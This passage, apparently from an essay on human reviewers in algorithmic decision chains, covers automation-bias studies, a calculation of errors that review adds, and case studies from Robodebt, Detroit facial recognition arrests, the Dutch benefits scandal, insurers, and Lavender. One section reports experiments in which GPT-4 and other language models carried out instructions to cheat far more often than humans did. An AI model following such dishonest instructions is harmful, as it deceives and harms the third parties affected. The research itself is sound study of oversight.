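
This is only partly good news, because the correct labels didn't help either. Participants decided wrongly on 22% of the clear videos and 31% of the blurred ones, so correct labels could have prevented many mistakes. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting an error. The second group was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and a 20-second clip puts people under less pressure than a battlefield does.

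Experts can also ignore a machine that is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI identified every confirmed case of serious narrowing of a heart valve. Without it, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of cases in the selected set of patients. With the AI's help, they agreed with each other more and worked faster, but their reporting patterns barely changed, especially among the most experienced.

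Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft, gave them advice, and let them change their answers. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. About half of the advice was correct, so cadets followed roughly 8% of the wrong advice and the public 18%. The cadets still had an advantage when the study adjusted for skill at the task. Their training may explain it, but they also took the test three years after the public did.

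Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, and call this algorithm aversion. The figure probably exaggerates people's distrust, because it counts everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was correct, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people whose first answer was already right. Kahn and colleagues describe it as a narrow measure that cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

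### What a reviewer knows that the machine does not

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) formalizes the idea that a second opinion helps most when its mistakes differ from those of the first. If the human's and the AI's prediction errors are negatively correlated, meaning they tend to err in opposite directions, the decision-maker can combine their predictions in a way that guarantees a better expected result, even when unsure how good each source is.

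*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers an ideal reasoner who weighs all evidence correctly. Such a person can never do worse by seeing the AI's output, but gains less from it the more it overlaps with what they already know. Any harm from AI advice must therefore come from how real people use it, for example by counting a score and the wage record behind it as separate evidence. A caseworker adds more by reading the claimant's letter, which contains information the model lacks, than by rereading the wage records, which mostly repeats the model's work.

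The most encouraging field evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which some workers could see an algorithm's risk predictions when deciding which reports to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. The workers shifted their investigations towards children at greater risk, but did not follow the predictions mechanically. Notes from their discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to information it did not contain.

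The trial compared workers who had the algorithm with workers who did not, so it shows directly that the algorithm improved the workers' decisions. The finding that workers also improved on the algorithm is a projection, because the algorithm did not decide any child's case alone. In that projection, people and the algorithm together do better than full automation on both efficiency and equity. This is still a good reason to doubt that reviewers usually make things worse, particularly where they can talk to colleagues and know things about a family that were never recorded in the database.

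### The net effect of review

Agencies often defend human review by pointing to the errors it catches, but they also need to count the errors it adds. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 500 are wrong. Reviewers catch 30% of the wrong ones, which removes 150 errors. They also override 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, which adds 190. The agency ends up with 540 errors instead of 500.

These reviewers are not guessing. They are 15 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one, and their *d*, the difference between the two override rates, is 0.28. They still do harm on balance because there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. In general, if a share *e* of outputs is wrong, and reviewers override a share *c* of the wrong outputs and a share *w* of the correct ones, review reduces the number of errors only if:

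*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

The table applies the same reviewers to models of different quality.

| Wrong outputs in 10,000 | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 198 | 268 |
| 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 880 |
| 3,000 | 900 | 140 | 2,240 |

At these rates, review helps only if the model is wrong more than 6.25% of the time. The same caseworkers can therefore reduce errors when the model is poor and add to them once the agency buys a better one. In the invented benefits chain, where 600 of the 2,000 flags are wrong, they would catch 180 errors and add 28.

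Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. When caseworkers review only fraud flags, each error they catch is a false accusation, and each one they add is a missed fraud. With 150 caught and 190 added, review is still worthwhile if a false accusation is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a missed fraud. Most people would probably put the ratio much higher. The same weighting counts against review if reviewers can only make outcomes harsher, for example by detaining defendants whom an algorithm recommends for release.

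### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

Research on accuracy cannot show whether people would refuse an output they knew to be wrongful. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with experiments on cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine report for them. The table shows how often they cheated, or set the machine up to cheat, in the first two studies.

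| Who reported the rolls | How the participant gave instructions | Share who cheated |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | None needed | About 5% |
| A machine following rules | Chose the number to report for each possible roll | About 25% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 85% |

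People asked for lies more often when they could do so less explicitly. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid thinking about what the machine will do to get it. Similarly, the manager of a benefits agency could ask a vendor for a model that "maximises recoveries" without asking anyone to accuse innocent people.

In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human or a language model to carry out. In the die-roll task, they were no more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask humans. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, humans complied with 42% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, while the language model GPT-4 complied with 93%. In a second task, participants could under-report their earnings to avoid a tax that went to the Red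 Cross. Humans complied with 26% of fully dishonest instructions and GPT-4 with 61%.

The human agents followed more than 96% of honest instructions, so they were not just disobedient. When they refused, they also gave up a bonus that the researchers paid for doing what the instruction asked. This is stronger evidence of conscience than the disobedience of people in laboratory studies who relayed orders to give shocks, since most of those people obeyed.

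Three other language models were also more compliant than the humans. Köbis and colleagues tested various warnings to stop the models from complying, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each user's instructions. General reminders about honesty worked less well. All four models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models would comply.

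The argument for keeping people in a chain does not depend on exact percentages. An organisation that uses a machine usually controls its instructions, so if it wants the machine to cheat, it can leave out the ban on cheating. It has much less control over the conscience of its staff. If a wrongful policy needs forty caseworkers to cooperate, forty people have a chance to refuse, complain or call a journalist.

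This argument has limits. An employer can choose its staff, and in a further study by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent based on its past reports preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. Participants in these experiments also risked only a small bonus, whereas a caseworker could lose a job.

A machine's advice may also influence the moral judgement of the person reviewing it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then decided how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 30 of them changed their answer, in almost equal proportions for the robot and the human. Of those 30, 28 changed it again after the opposite advice. No control group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from repeating the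 question. Even so, a reviewer whose moral judgement shifts with each recommendation is a weak safeguard against bad recommendations.

The most serious limit on human refusal is that people have to recognise the wrong. Köbis's human agents read messages that openly asked them to cheat. But if a manager asks for higher recoveries and a vendor tunes the model accordingly, the caseworker sees a score of 0.93 in an ordinary-looking file, with no sign of the dishonest aim behind it. Refusal therefore protects people best against open wrongdoing, and much less against wrongdoing introduced before the model produces a score.

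### Robodebt and the staff who objected

Even people who recognise a wrong may be unable to stop it. Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019. The scheme, which used no AI in the modern sense, divided the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office by 26 and compared the result with the income that benefit recipients had declared each fortnight. If the average was higher and the recipient did not supply records to explain it, the department could treat the difference as undeclared income and demand repayment.

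The calculation fails for anyone with an uneven income. For example, someone might earn 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly declare no income while claiming benefits for the other half. Their yearly total of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 a fortnight, so under the scheme they would appear to have hidden 1,000 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights they claimed benefits.

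Before Robodebt, compliance officers normally investigated such a discrepancy, for instance by asking the employer for payroll records. This was slow, which limited how many people the department could pursue. Robodebt removed most of this work and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old.

Front-line staff warned their managers that averaging was producing debts people did not owe. In early 2017 one compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, about these concerns. Campbell referred them to senior officials, but the department went on using averages.

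Other warnings also failed. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that the law did not permit debts based on this kind of averaging. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled in several cases that such debts had no legal basis. The department neither appealed nor changed its practice. It kept relying on averages alone until November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than 1.7 billion dollars from over 400,000 people.

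The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that cabinet had approved the scheme based on misleading information, and that Campbell did nothing of substance when she learned facts that showed the scheme was illegal.

Robodebt is evidence both for and against human relays. The staff caught the error without special technical knowledge. But the letters went out whether or not staff agreed, so their objections were only advice to people who had reasons to ignore it. In Baum and Laux's terms, the staff who objected were neither gates nor switches. Some staff also did the averaging themselves in the scheme's early manual phase, so human involvement alone did not prevent the harm.

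A right to refuse individual cases would have helped some recipients, but it could not have made the calculation lawful. Only someone with authority over the whole scheme could have done that, by acting on what the staff reported. An agency that wants its human relays to serve as a check therefore has to decide in advance who must respond to their warnings and what happens to the scheme until they do.

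### Mercy and prejudice

Refusal is a form of discretion, which officials can use well or badly. This is the central problem of *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, in which the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that street-level bureaucrats, such as teachers, police officers and social workers, in effect make policy through their decisions in individual cases. They have to treat everyone alike by following rules, but also respond to each person's circumstances. Green, who draws on Lipsky, notes that no objective formula can determine how to balance the two.

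A caseworker with discretion can accept a letter that arrives two days late because the claimant was in hospital, but can also accept late letters only from people who seem respectable. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka worked in an American anti-poverty agency while studying it. His book *When the State Meets the Street* (2017) describes how the pressures of the job push officials towards narrow habits. Some become indifferent, some treat every client as a suspect, and others devote themselves to a few clients at the expense of the rest.

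In American courts, overriding an algorithm can do harm. Many judges receive an algorithm's estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and they are free to depart from it. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release people and detain them instead. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so the human relay adds prejudice to whatever bias the algorithm already has.

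*Better Together?* suggests the opposite. In that trial, workers with access to the algorithm investigated fewer Black families, and hospital admissions fell, especially among disadvantaged groups. These workers made their decisions partly through discussion, whereas a judge usually decides alone. Having to explain a departure from the algorithm to colleagues may restrain prejudice, but this is only a guess because the two settings differ in many other ways.

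Discretion also makes override rates harder to interpret. Suppose a claimant hid 40 euros of income to pay for a child's medicine, and the caseworker records this as an honest mistake so that the claimant repays the money without a penalty. The model correctly flagged fraud, so an auditor would count this case among the 190 correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overrode. Some of those overrides may be acts of mercy that the public would approve of, and others may be favours to people the caseworker liked. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to read the caseworkers' reasons and check whether claimants of a different race or class with the same score and a similar story got the same treatment.

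## Five chains in practice: arrests, benefits, insurance and targeting

Court files, parliamentary inquiries and leaked documents let us follow some real chains from person to person. In each of the five cases below, two of them from health insurance, somebody had the formal power to stop a wrong output and did not use it, or used it too late. The cases became public because of those failures, whereas a caseworker who clears a wrongly flagged claimant gives nobody a reason to sue. The cases therefore show how human relays fail, but not how often.

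### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. In January 2020 the police arrested Robert Williams, who had been nowhere near the store. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, calls his case the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false facial recognition match (*Williams v. City of Detroit*). Most of the detail comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives only Williams's side. The city admitted some of it and denied much of the rest in its *Defendants' Answer to Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2023).

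A sales assistant had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the police did nothing with the case for five months. Then a detective, Levan Adams, took a still from the security video and asked for a facial recognition search. The still was dark and blurry, and the thief's face was turned away and half hidden by his cap. An analyst forwarded it to the Michigan State Police, who sent back a single name three days later.

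The search matched an expired driver's licence photo of Williams. According to the ACLU, the state also had his current licence photo on file, but the search did not return it as a likely match. The city admits that the state police's report carried a prominent warning that it was not a positive identification. It also admits that the report gave no confidence score and no other candidates, and that nobody in the department asked for either. A single name was easier to treat as an identification than a list of six possible faces, which the detectives would have had to narrow down.

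Another detective, Donald Bussa, took over in May 2019. He tried to show photos to people who had been in the store, but a Shinola representative told him the company did not want to force its employees to appear in court. He turned instead to Katherine Johnston, a contractor who worked on theft prevention for Shinola. She had not been in the store and had seen the thief only in the same video.

The city admits that Johnston picked Williams from six photos on 30 July, but denies the ACLU's account of how this happened. The ACLU alleges that a detective had already told her about the facial recognition match, that she compared the photos with a still she had brought, and that Bussa, who knew which man was the suspect, stood a few feet away.

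Bussa wrote a warrant request the same day. He reported that facial recognition had produced "a hit" and that Johnston had identified Williams, but left out that she had not witnessed the theft. His own supervisors were out of the office, so he got a signature from a sergeant in the timekeeping section who, the ACLU says, had no investigative experience. Prosecutors and then a magistrate approved the request without receiving the video.

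| Link | What they had | Time | Could they refuse? | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State police | The still | 3 days | Yes, by returning no lead | One name, marked as a lead only |
| Detective Bussa | The lead and the video | 11 weeks | Yes | Six photos, with Williams as the suspect |
| Johnston | The photos and, allegedly, the still | One sitting | Yes, by picking nobody | An identification |
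| Timekeeping sergeant | The warrant request | Less than a day | Yes | A supervisor's signature |
| Prosecutors | The request without the video | 24 days | Yes | Permission to seek a warrant |
| Magistrate | The same | About a day | Yes | A warrant |
| Arresting officers | The warrant | Over 4 months | Hardly | Williams, in handcuffs |

Fifteen months passed between the theft and the arrest, so haste explains little here. Officers handcuffed Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. According to the ACLU, two investigators showed him the still the next day, and he held it next to his own face. They could see that he was not the thief but told him they had no authority to release him, and he waited about eight more hours. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest.

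### Counting one photograph twice

The magistrate's two apparently separate pieces of evidence, a facial recognition hit and a witness identification, both came from the same blurry still. The software had searched for someone who looked like the man in the picture, and Johnston then confirmed that Williams looked like him. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes one of Williams's lawyers, Philip Mayor, who says this amounts to using a computer "to create a rigged lineup".

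The second step added little, as a simple calculation shows. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, guessed that the technology used by itself would misidentify people 96% of the time. If his guess is right, 40 of every 1,000 leads name the right person and 960 name someone who looks similar.

Suppose that a person comparing photos with the original still image picks the suspect 80% of the time if he is guilty and 70% if he is an innocent lookalike. (These two figures are invented.) That person confirms 32 correct leads and 672 wrong ones, so a confirmed lead is right only 4.5% of the time. A real eyewitness might confirm 70% of the correct leads and just 10% of the wrong ones, or 28 correct leads and 96 wrong ones. A confirmed lead would then be right 23% of the time, which is much better but still a poor reason to arrest anyone.

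Each person later in the chain signed off on the case without adding evidence. The sergeant, the prosecutors and the magistrate could all have asked where Johnston had been standing when the thief came in, and the answer would probably have ended the case.

### What happened to the people in the Detroit chain

At a public meeting in July 2020, Craig called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the city's chief lawyer said Detroit would concede liability. Three years later, the city denied most of the allegations in its formal answer. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported that the city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability and paid Williams $300,000.

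Williams's lawyers hired Perry Tarrant, a former assistant police chief, to assess the investigation. His *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (2023) lists official reprimands for Adams, who had requested the search, and for a captain, Rodney Cox. Tarrant criticises the department for not holding Bussa or his lieutenant accountable, and notes Bussa's testimony that he still thought his actions were appropriate. He also blames a lack of training, and pressure from Shinola's theft investigators to make an arrest. Tarrant was a paid expert for Williams's side, but the reprimands are a matter of record.

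Bussa also handled a 2019 assault and larceny case in which a facial recognition search produced the name of Michael Oliver, who later sued as well. His lawsuit is over, according to Kamani's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* (2026).

### The 2024 rules and the arrests since

The settlement's rules are attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Detroit police may now use facial recognition only on still images, and only to investigate serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign each lead. Two commanding officers must then approve any arrest or warrant request in writing.

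Five signatures alone would be weak protection, since all five people could be relying on the same still image. The more useful rules require new evidence. Police cannot arrest someone based only on a facial recognition lead and a lineup; they also need independent, reliable evidence. They need such evidence before holding a photo lineup too, and may show the photos only to someone who saw the suspect in person. The officer who shows the photos must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness about the facial recognition search.

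The lead report must also disclose the flaws in the image and how many other photos of the same person the database contains. In the Williams case, this could have prompted someone to ask why the search had matched his old licence photo instead of his current one.

In September 2019, nearly four months before the arrest, Detroit had banned facial recognition searches for thefts like this one. According to the ACLU, the new policy did not require anyone to review warrants already issued. The settlement requires an audit of arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed a facial recognition lead. If the audit finds an arrest without independent evidence, the police must notify the prosecutor. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

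Michigan Public counted at least three publicly known false arrests of this kind in Detroit by the time of the settlement. In one of them, in 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking while she was heavily pregnant, although the carjacker had not been visibly pregnant.

The agreement binds only Detroit, and similar cases have continued elsewhere. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. US Marshals arrested a Tennessee grandmother at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* (2026)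 reports that her complaint alleges police treated the match as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it. In Reno, a wrongful-arrest suit raises questions about officers' training and their reliance on private security systems, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026).

A Kentucky case suggests that a written rule is not enough. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to his complaint, the department's policy already treated facial recognition as a source of leads only. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss his suit against the detective. In Detroit, the lead report itself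 carried a warning in capital letters. If the allegations are right, the rule in both places worked only if the detective followed it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to contain errors, and officials reviewed the ones with the highest scores. The model was self-learning, meaning it adjusted itself to past results without anyone programming each change. DutchNews.nl (2021) reported that one of its categories was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Not having Dutch citizenship raised the score.

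Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that officials who reviewed a flagged application got no information about why the model had given it a high score. They had the family's file and the power to clear the family, but an unexplained high score was in effect an instruction to look for something wrong, without any indication of what. If officials had seen that foreign nationality contributed to the score, some might have discounted it or complained. The lack of an explanation therefore made it harder for them to correct an error or refuse to apply a wrongful criterion.

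The rules then turned small flaws into large debts. A parliamentary committee described the system in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"). For years the tax authority took an all-or-nothing approach. A family that had received 10,000 euros but could not prove it had paid the last 500 euros of its own share of the costs might have to repay all 10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. An official who correctly identified a missing receipt could therefore still help ruin a family.

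Strict rules also make a bad model look accurate. Suppose 30% of applications contain a small flaw, and officials review only the 1,000 applications the model flags. They will find about 300 flawed ones even if the model chose at random, and the applications they never open will appear flawless. If a self-learning model then trains on those results, it will keep flagging the same kinds of families.

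Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud, disproportionately people from ethnic minorities. The model was not responsible for all of these accusations. *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), Amnesty International's questions and answers on its own report, calls the model a small but important and neglected part of the scandal. People rather than the model selected other families, who came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency. It is unclear how long reviewers spent on a typical file.

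At least one person in the chain objected. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. As with Robodebt, her advice reached senior officials but changed nothing for years. Palmen joined the government in 2024 as the state secretary responsible for compensating the victims.

The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It apologised, promised victims at least 30,000 euros each, and in 2022 acknowledged institutional racism at the tax authority. The Dutch data protection regulator fined the authority 2.75 million euros for its use of nationality data. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in February 2024 that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed, and that such a scandal could happen again.

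Data-driven fraud profiling is still disputed. In May 2026, a commission urged the Netherlands to halt it because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a system called PxDx to check whether the test or treatment on a claim was one the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the system put the claim in a batch for a company doctor to deny. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

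Cigna's doctors could deny claims without opening the patient's file. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit", and said that 50 denials took ten seconds. Records show that one medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials took 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, so the savings depended on doctors not reading the files. The doctors could presumably have opened any file, and in that sense had the authority to refuse, but no one could open 60,000 files in a month.

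Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures. The company also says that the review takes place after treatment and so does not prevent anyone from getting care. This is a fair point about the severity of the harm, though the patient may still get an unexpected bill. Cigna's reply also raises the question of why the process needs a doctor. The doctor's signature makes code matching look like a medical judgement even if it is a clerical task, and 1.2 seconds is too short if the task does require medical judgement.

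Only the patient is likely to examine such a claim closely, by appealing. In 2021, customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials covered by federal data, according to PBS News Hour. But in 2023, the chair of a congressional committee requesting documents from Cigna noted that members of its Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older people) appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure. Cigna or a reviewer overturned about 80% of the appealed refusals, ProPublica reported. Applied to 300,000 denials, these two appeal rates would produce 600 or 60,000 appeals, and a company that received only 600 would learn very little about its mistakes.

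Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In March 2025 a judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest go ahead.

### naviHealth's target

Staff at naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth, had much more time and information than Cigna's doctors. They managed the care of older patients who had left hospital for a nursing home. An algorithm, nH Predict, compared each new patient with records of earlier patients and estimated how many days of care the new patient would need. A case manager followed the patient's progress, and a company doctor had to approve any decision to stop paying.

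The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's prediction, and later within 1%. Suppose a case manager has 50 patients with a predicted stay of 17 days each, or 850 days in all. A 1% margin allows eight or nine extra days across all 50 patients. If one patient develops an infection and needs two more weeks, the manager can stay within the target only by sending others home early. The manager can see that the prediction is wrong for this patient but has a strong reason to follow it anyway.

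The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) describes the complaint. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. The suit alleges that the company stopped paying after 19 days of therapy and that his family then paid for his care until he died. It also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from nH Predict's predictions. UnitedHealth replies that the tool is only a guide to what care a patient may need, and that doctors make coverage decisions under the government's criteria.

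The suit is best known for the allegation that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, this means 200 appeals and 180 reversals, so the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 180 to 99,980. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 90% is probably too high for denials as a whole, but nobody can tell by how much.

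A US Senate subcommittee provided firmer evidence in October 2024, when it found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The finding does not show that the algorithm caused the increase.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims and kept two, both about whether UnitedHealth had broken its contract with patients. In September 2026 Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, reported in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the company had since had to hand over internal information. That information could settle whether case managers lost their jobs for overriding the prediction.

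### Lavender

The evidence about military targeting is much weaker, because armies at war do not publish the equivalent of a warrant request. The best-known account, *Lavender* by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They described an AI system called Lavender that, in the first weeks of the war, marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

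According to these officers, the army gave sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. An intelligence officer then spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man. Nobody required the officer to find out why the system had marked the target or to look at the raw intelligence. One source recalled that officers checked more thoroughly at first and later came to rely on the system.

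The Conversation described another system, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the military when a marked man returned home, often to his family. Other people then planned and carried out the strike. If the account is right, the people at the end of the chain knew the address and the time but had little way to judge whether the man was a fighter.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. That would mean 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on it. Checking whether a target is male catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. It misses a man who shares a fighter's name, or a civilian who has been given a fighter's old phone. At 20 seconds each, one officer would need about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, to check all 37,000.

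The sources also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets. An officer who spent an hour on each name would have been more careful but looked less productive.

The Israeli military denies most of this. It says it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the software is a tool for cross-referencing intelligence. It also says analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it is lawful.

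Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the two accounts partly agree. Both describe software that gathers information for a human who approves the target, but they differ about how the human reviews that information first. The military's description would be compatible with oversight if analysts examined the evidence, but gathering data is not the same as analysing it, and nobody can do much analysis in 20 seconds. The time officers spent on each target is therefore the most important fact in dispute. Logs of when they opened and approved each file could probably settle it, but the public has only the officers' word and the army's denial.

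### What failed in each chain

The remedy depends on which part of a chain failed. Giving the detectives more time would probably not have helped Williams, since they already had months. Giving naviHealth's case managers more information would have done little for patients if the managers already knew the patients were ill but had a target to meet. At Cigna, even perfect files would not have helped if the doctors had no time to read them.

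In the table, "established" means the point rests on an official finding, an admission or internal records. "Alleged" means it rests on a lawsuit, a party's expert or anonymous sources. "Reported" means journalists published it and no court has ruled on it.

| Chain | Information | Time | Authority | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit police | Established: one name, with no score or alternatives. The warrant request omitted that the witness was not there | No failure: 15 months | Alleged: investigators who saw the mistake could not release Williams | Alleged: pressure from Shinola's investigators |
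| Dutch tax authority | Amnesty's finding: reviewers got no reasons for a score | Unclear | Established: the all-or-nothing approach turned small flaws into full repayment | Established: political pressure to be tough on fraud |
| Cigna | Established: doctors could deny claims without opening files | Established: 1.2 seconds on average | Doctors could refuse in principle | Savings depended on speed |
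| naviHealth | No clear failure: staff followed the patient's progress | No clear failure | Alleged: dismissal for departing from the prediction | Reported: stays within 1% of the prediction |
| Israeli military | Alleged and denied: no need to see the raw intelligence | Alleged and denied: about 20 seconds | Alleged: officers rejected targets mainly for being women | Alleged: pressure for more targets |

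## Who gets blamed when a chain causes harm

The Detroit police reprimanded the detective who requested the facial recognition search for Robert Williams, but not the one who sought the warrant. Blame often misses the person whose choice mattered most. Researchers have measured where blame falls by letting people pay to punish those who treated them unfairly, or by asking observers how much blame each person deserves. In most of these experiments, people who hand a decision to somebody else get less blame for the result, and some of the blame they avoid can fall on someone who had little say in it.

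### Delegating an unfair choice

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four: a decider, a deputy and two receivers. The decider could split 20 points equally, or take nine, give the deputy nine and leave each receiver with one. The decider could also pass the choice to the deputy, who then had to make it. Receivers stated in advance what they would do in each case, and one of them, picked at random, could spend one point, worth three Swiss francs, to take up to seven points from the others.

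In another version, the decider could pass the choice to a computerised die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. The table shows the average number of points receivers took.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from the decider | Taken from the deputy |
|---|---|---|
| The decider | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The deputy, after the decider passed on the choice | 1.31 | 3.96 |
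| The decider, in the die version | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Deciders who passed the choice to a deputy avoided about 70% of the punishment. Total punishment hardly changed (5.02 points against 5.27), so it moved from one person to another. Passing the choice to the die protected deciders less, but total punishment fell by about a quarter because receivers did not shift the difference onto anyone else.

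The pattern persisted when another 96 students gained experience over ten rounds in changing groups. Receivers did not become any stricter with deciders who delegated. The deciders learned from this and delegated more often, going from 53% of the time in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

Bartling and Fischbacher explain the punishments with a measure that holds a person responsible for a bad outcome to the extent that their action made it more likely. Given how people behaved, the chance of an unfair split was about 39% at the start of the game. Passing the choice to a deputy raised it to 40%, since 40% of deputies chose unfairly, and the deputy's unfair choice then raised it to 100%. On this measure, the deputy has about 98% of the responsibility.

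Receivers were slightly less forgiving. When the deputy chose unfairly, a quarter of the points they took from the two players came from the decider. They may have misjudged how deputies usually behave, but they may also have blamed the decider for not guaranteeing a fair result when he could have.

### Intermediaries who could not be fair

Those deputies had a fair option. In *Shifting the Blame when Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman removed that option for the intermediary. Their deciders, in California, could split 20 dollars equally or choose one of two unfair splits. Both unfair splits gave the decider and the intermediary nine dollars each, one receiver two dollars and the other receiver nothing. If the decider delegated, the intermediary could choose only which receiver got nothing.

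Receivers still punished the intermediary. When the decider delegated, the average amount they took from the decider fell from $2.58 to $1.92, while the amount they took from the intermediary rose from $0.95 to $1.72. The probability measure cannot explain this, because an unfair split was certain before the intermediary acted.

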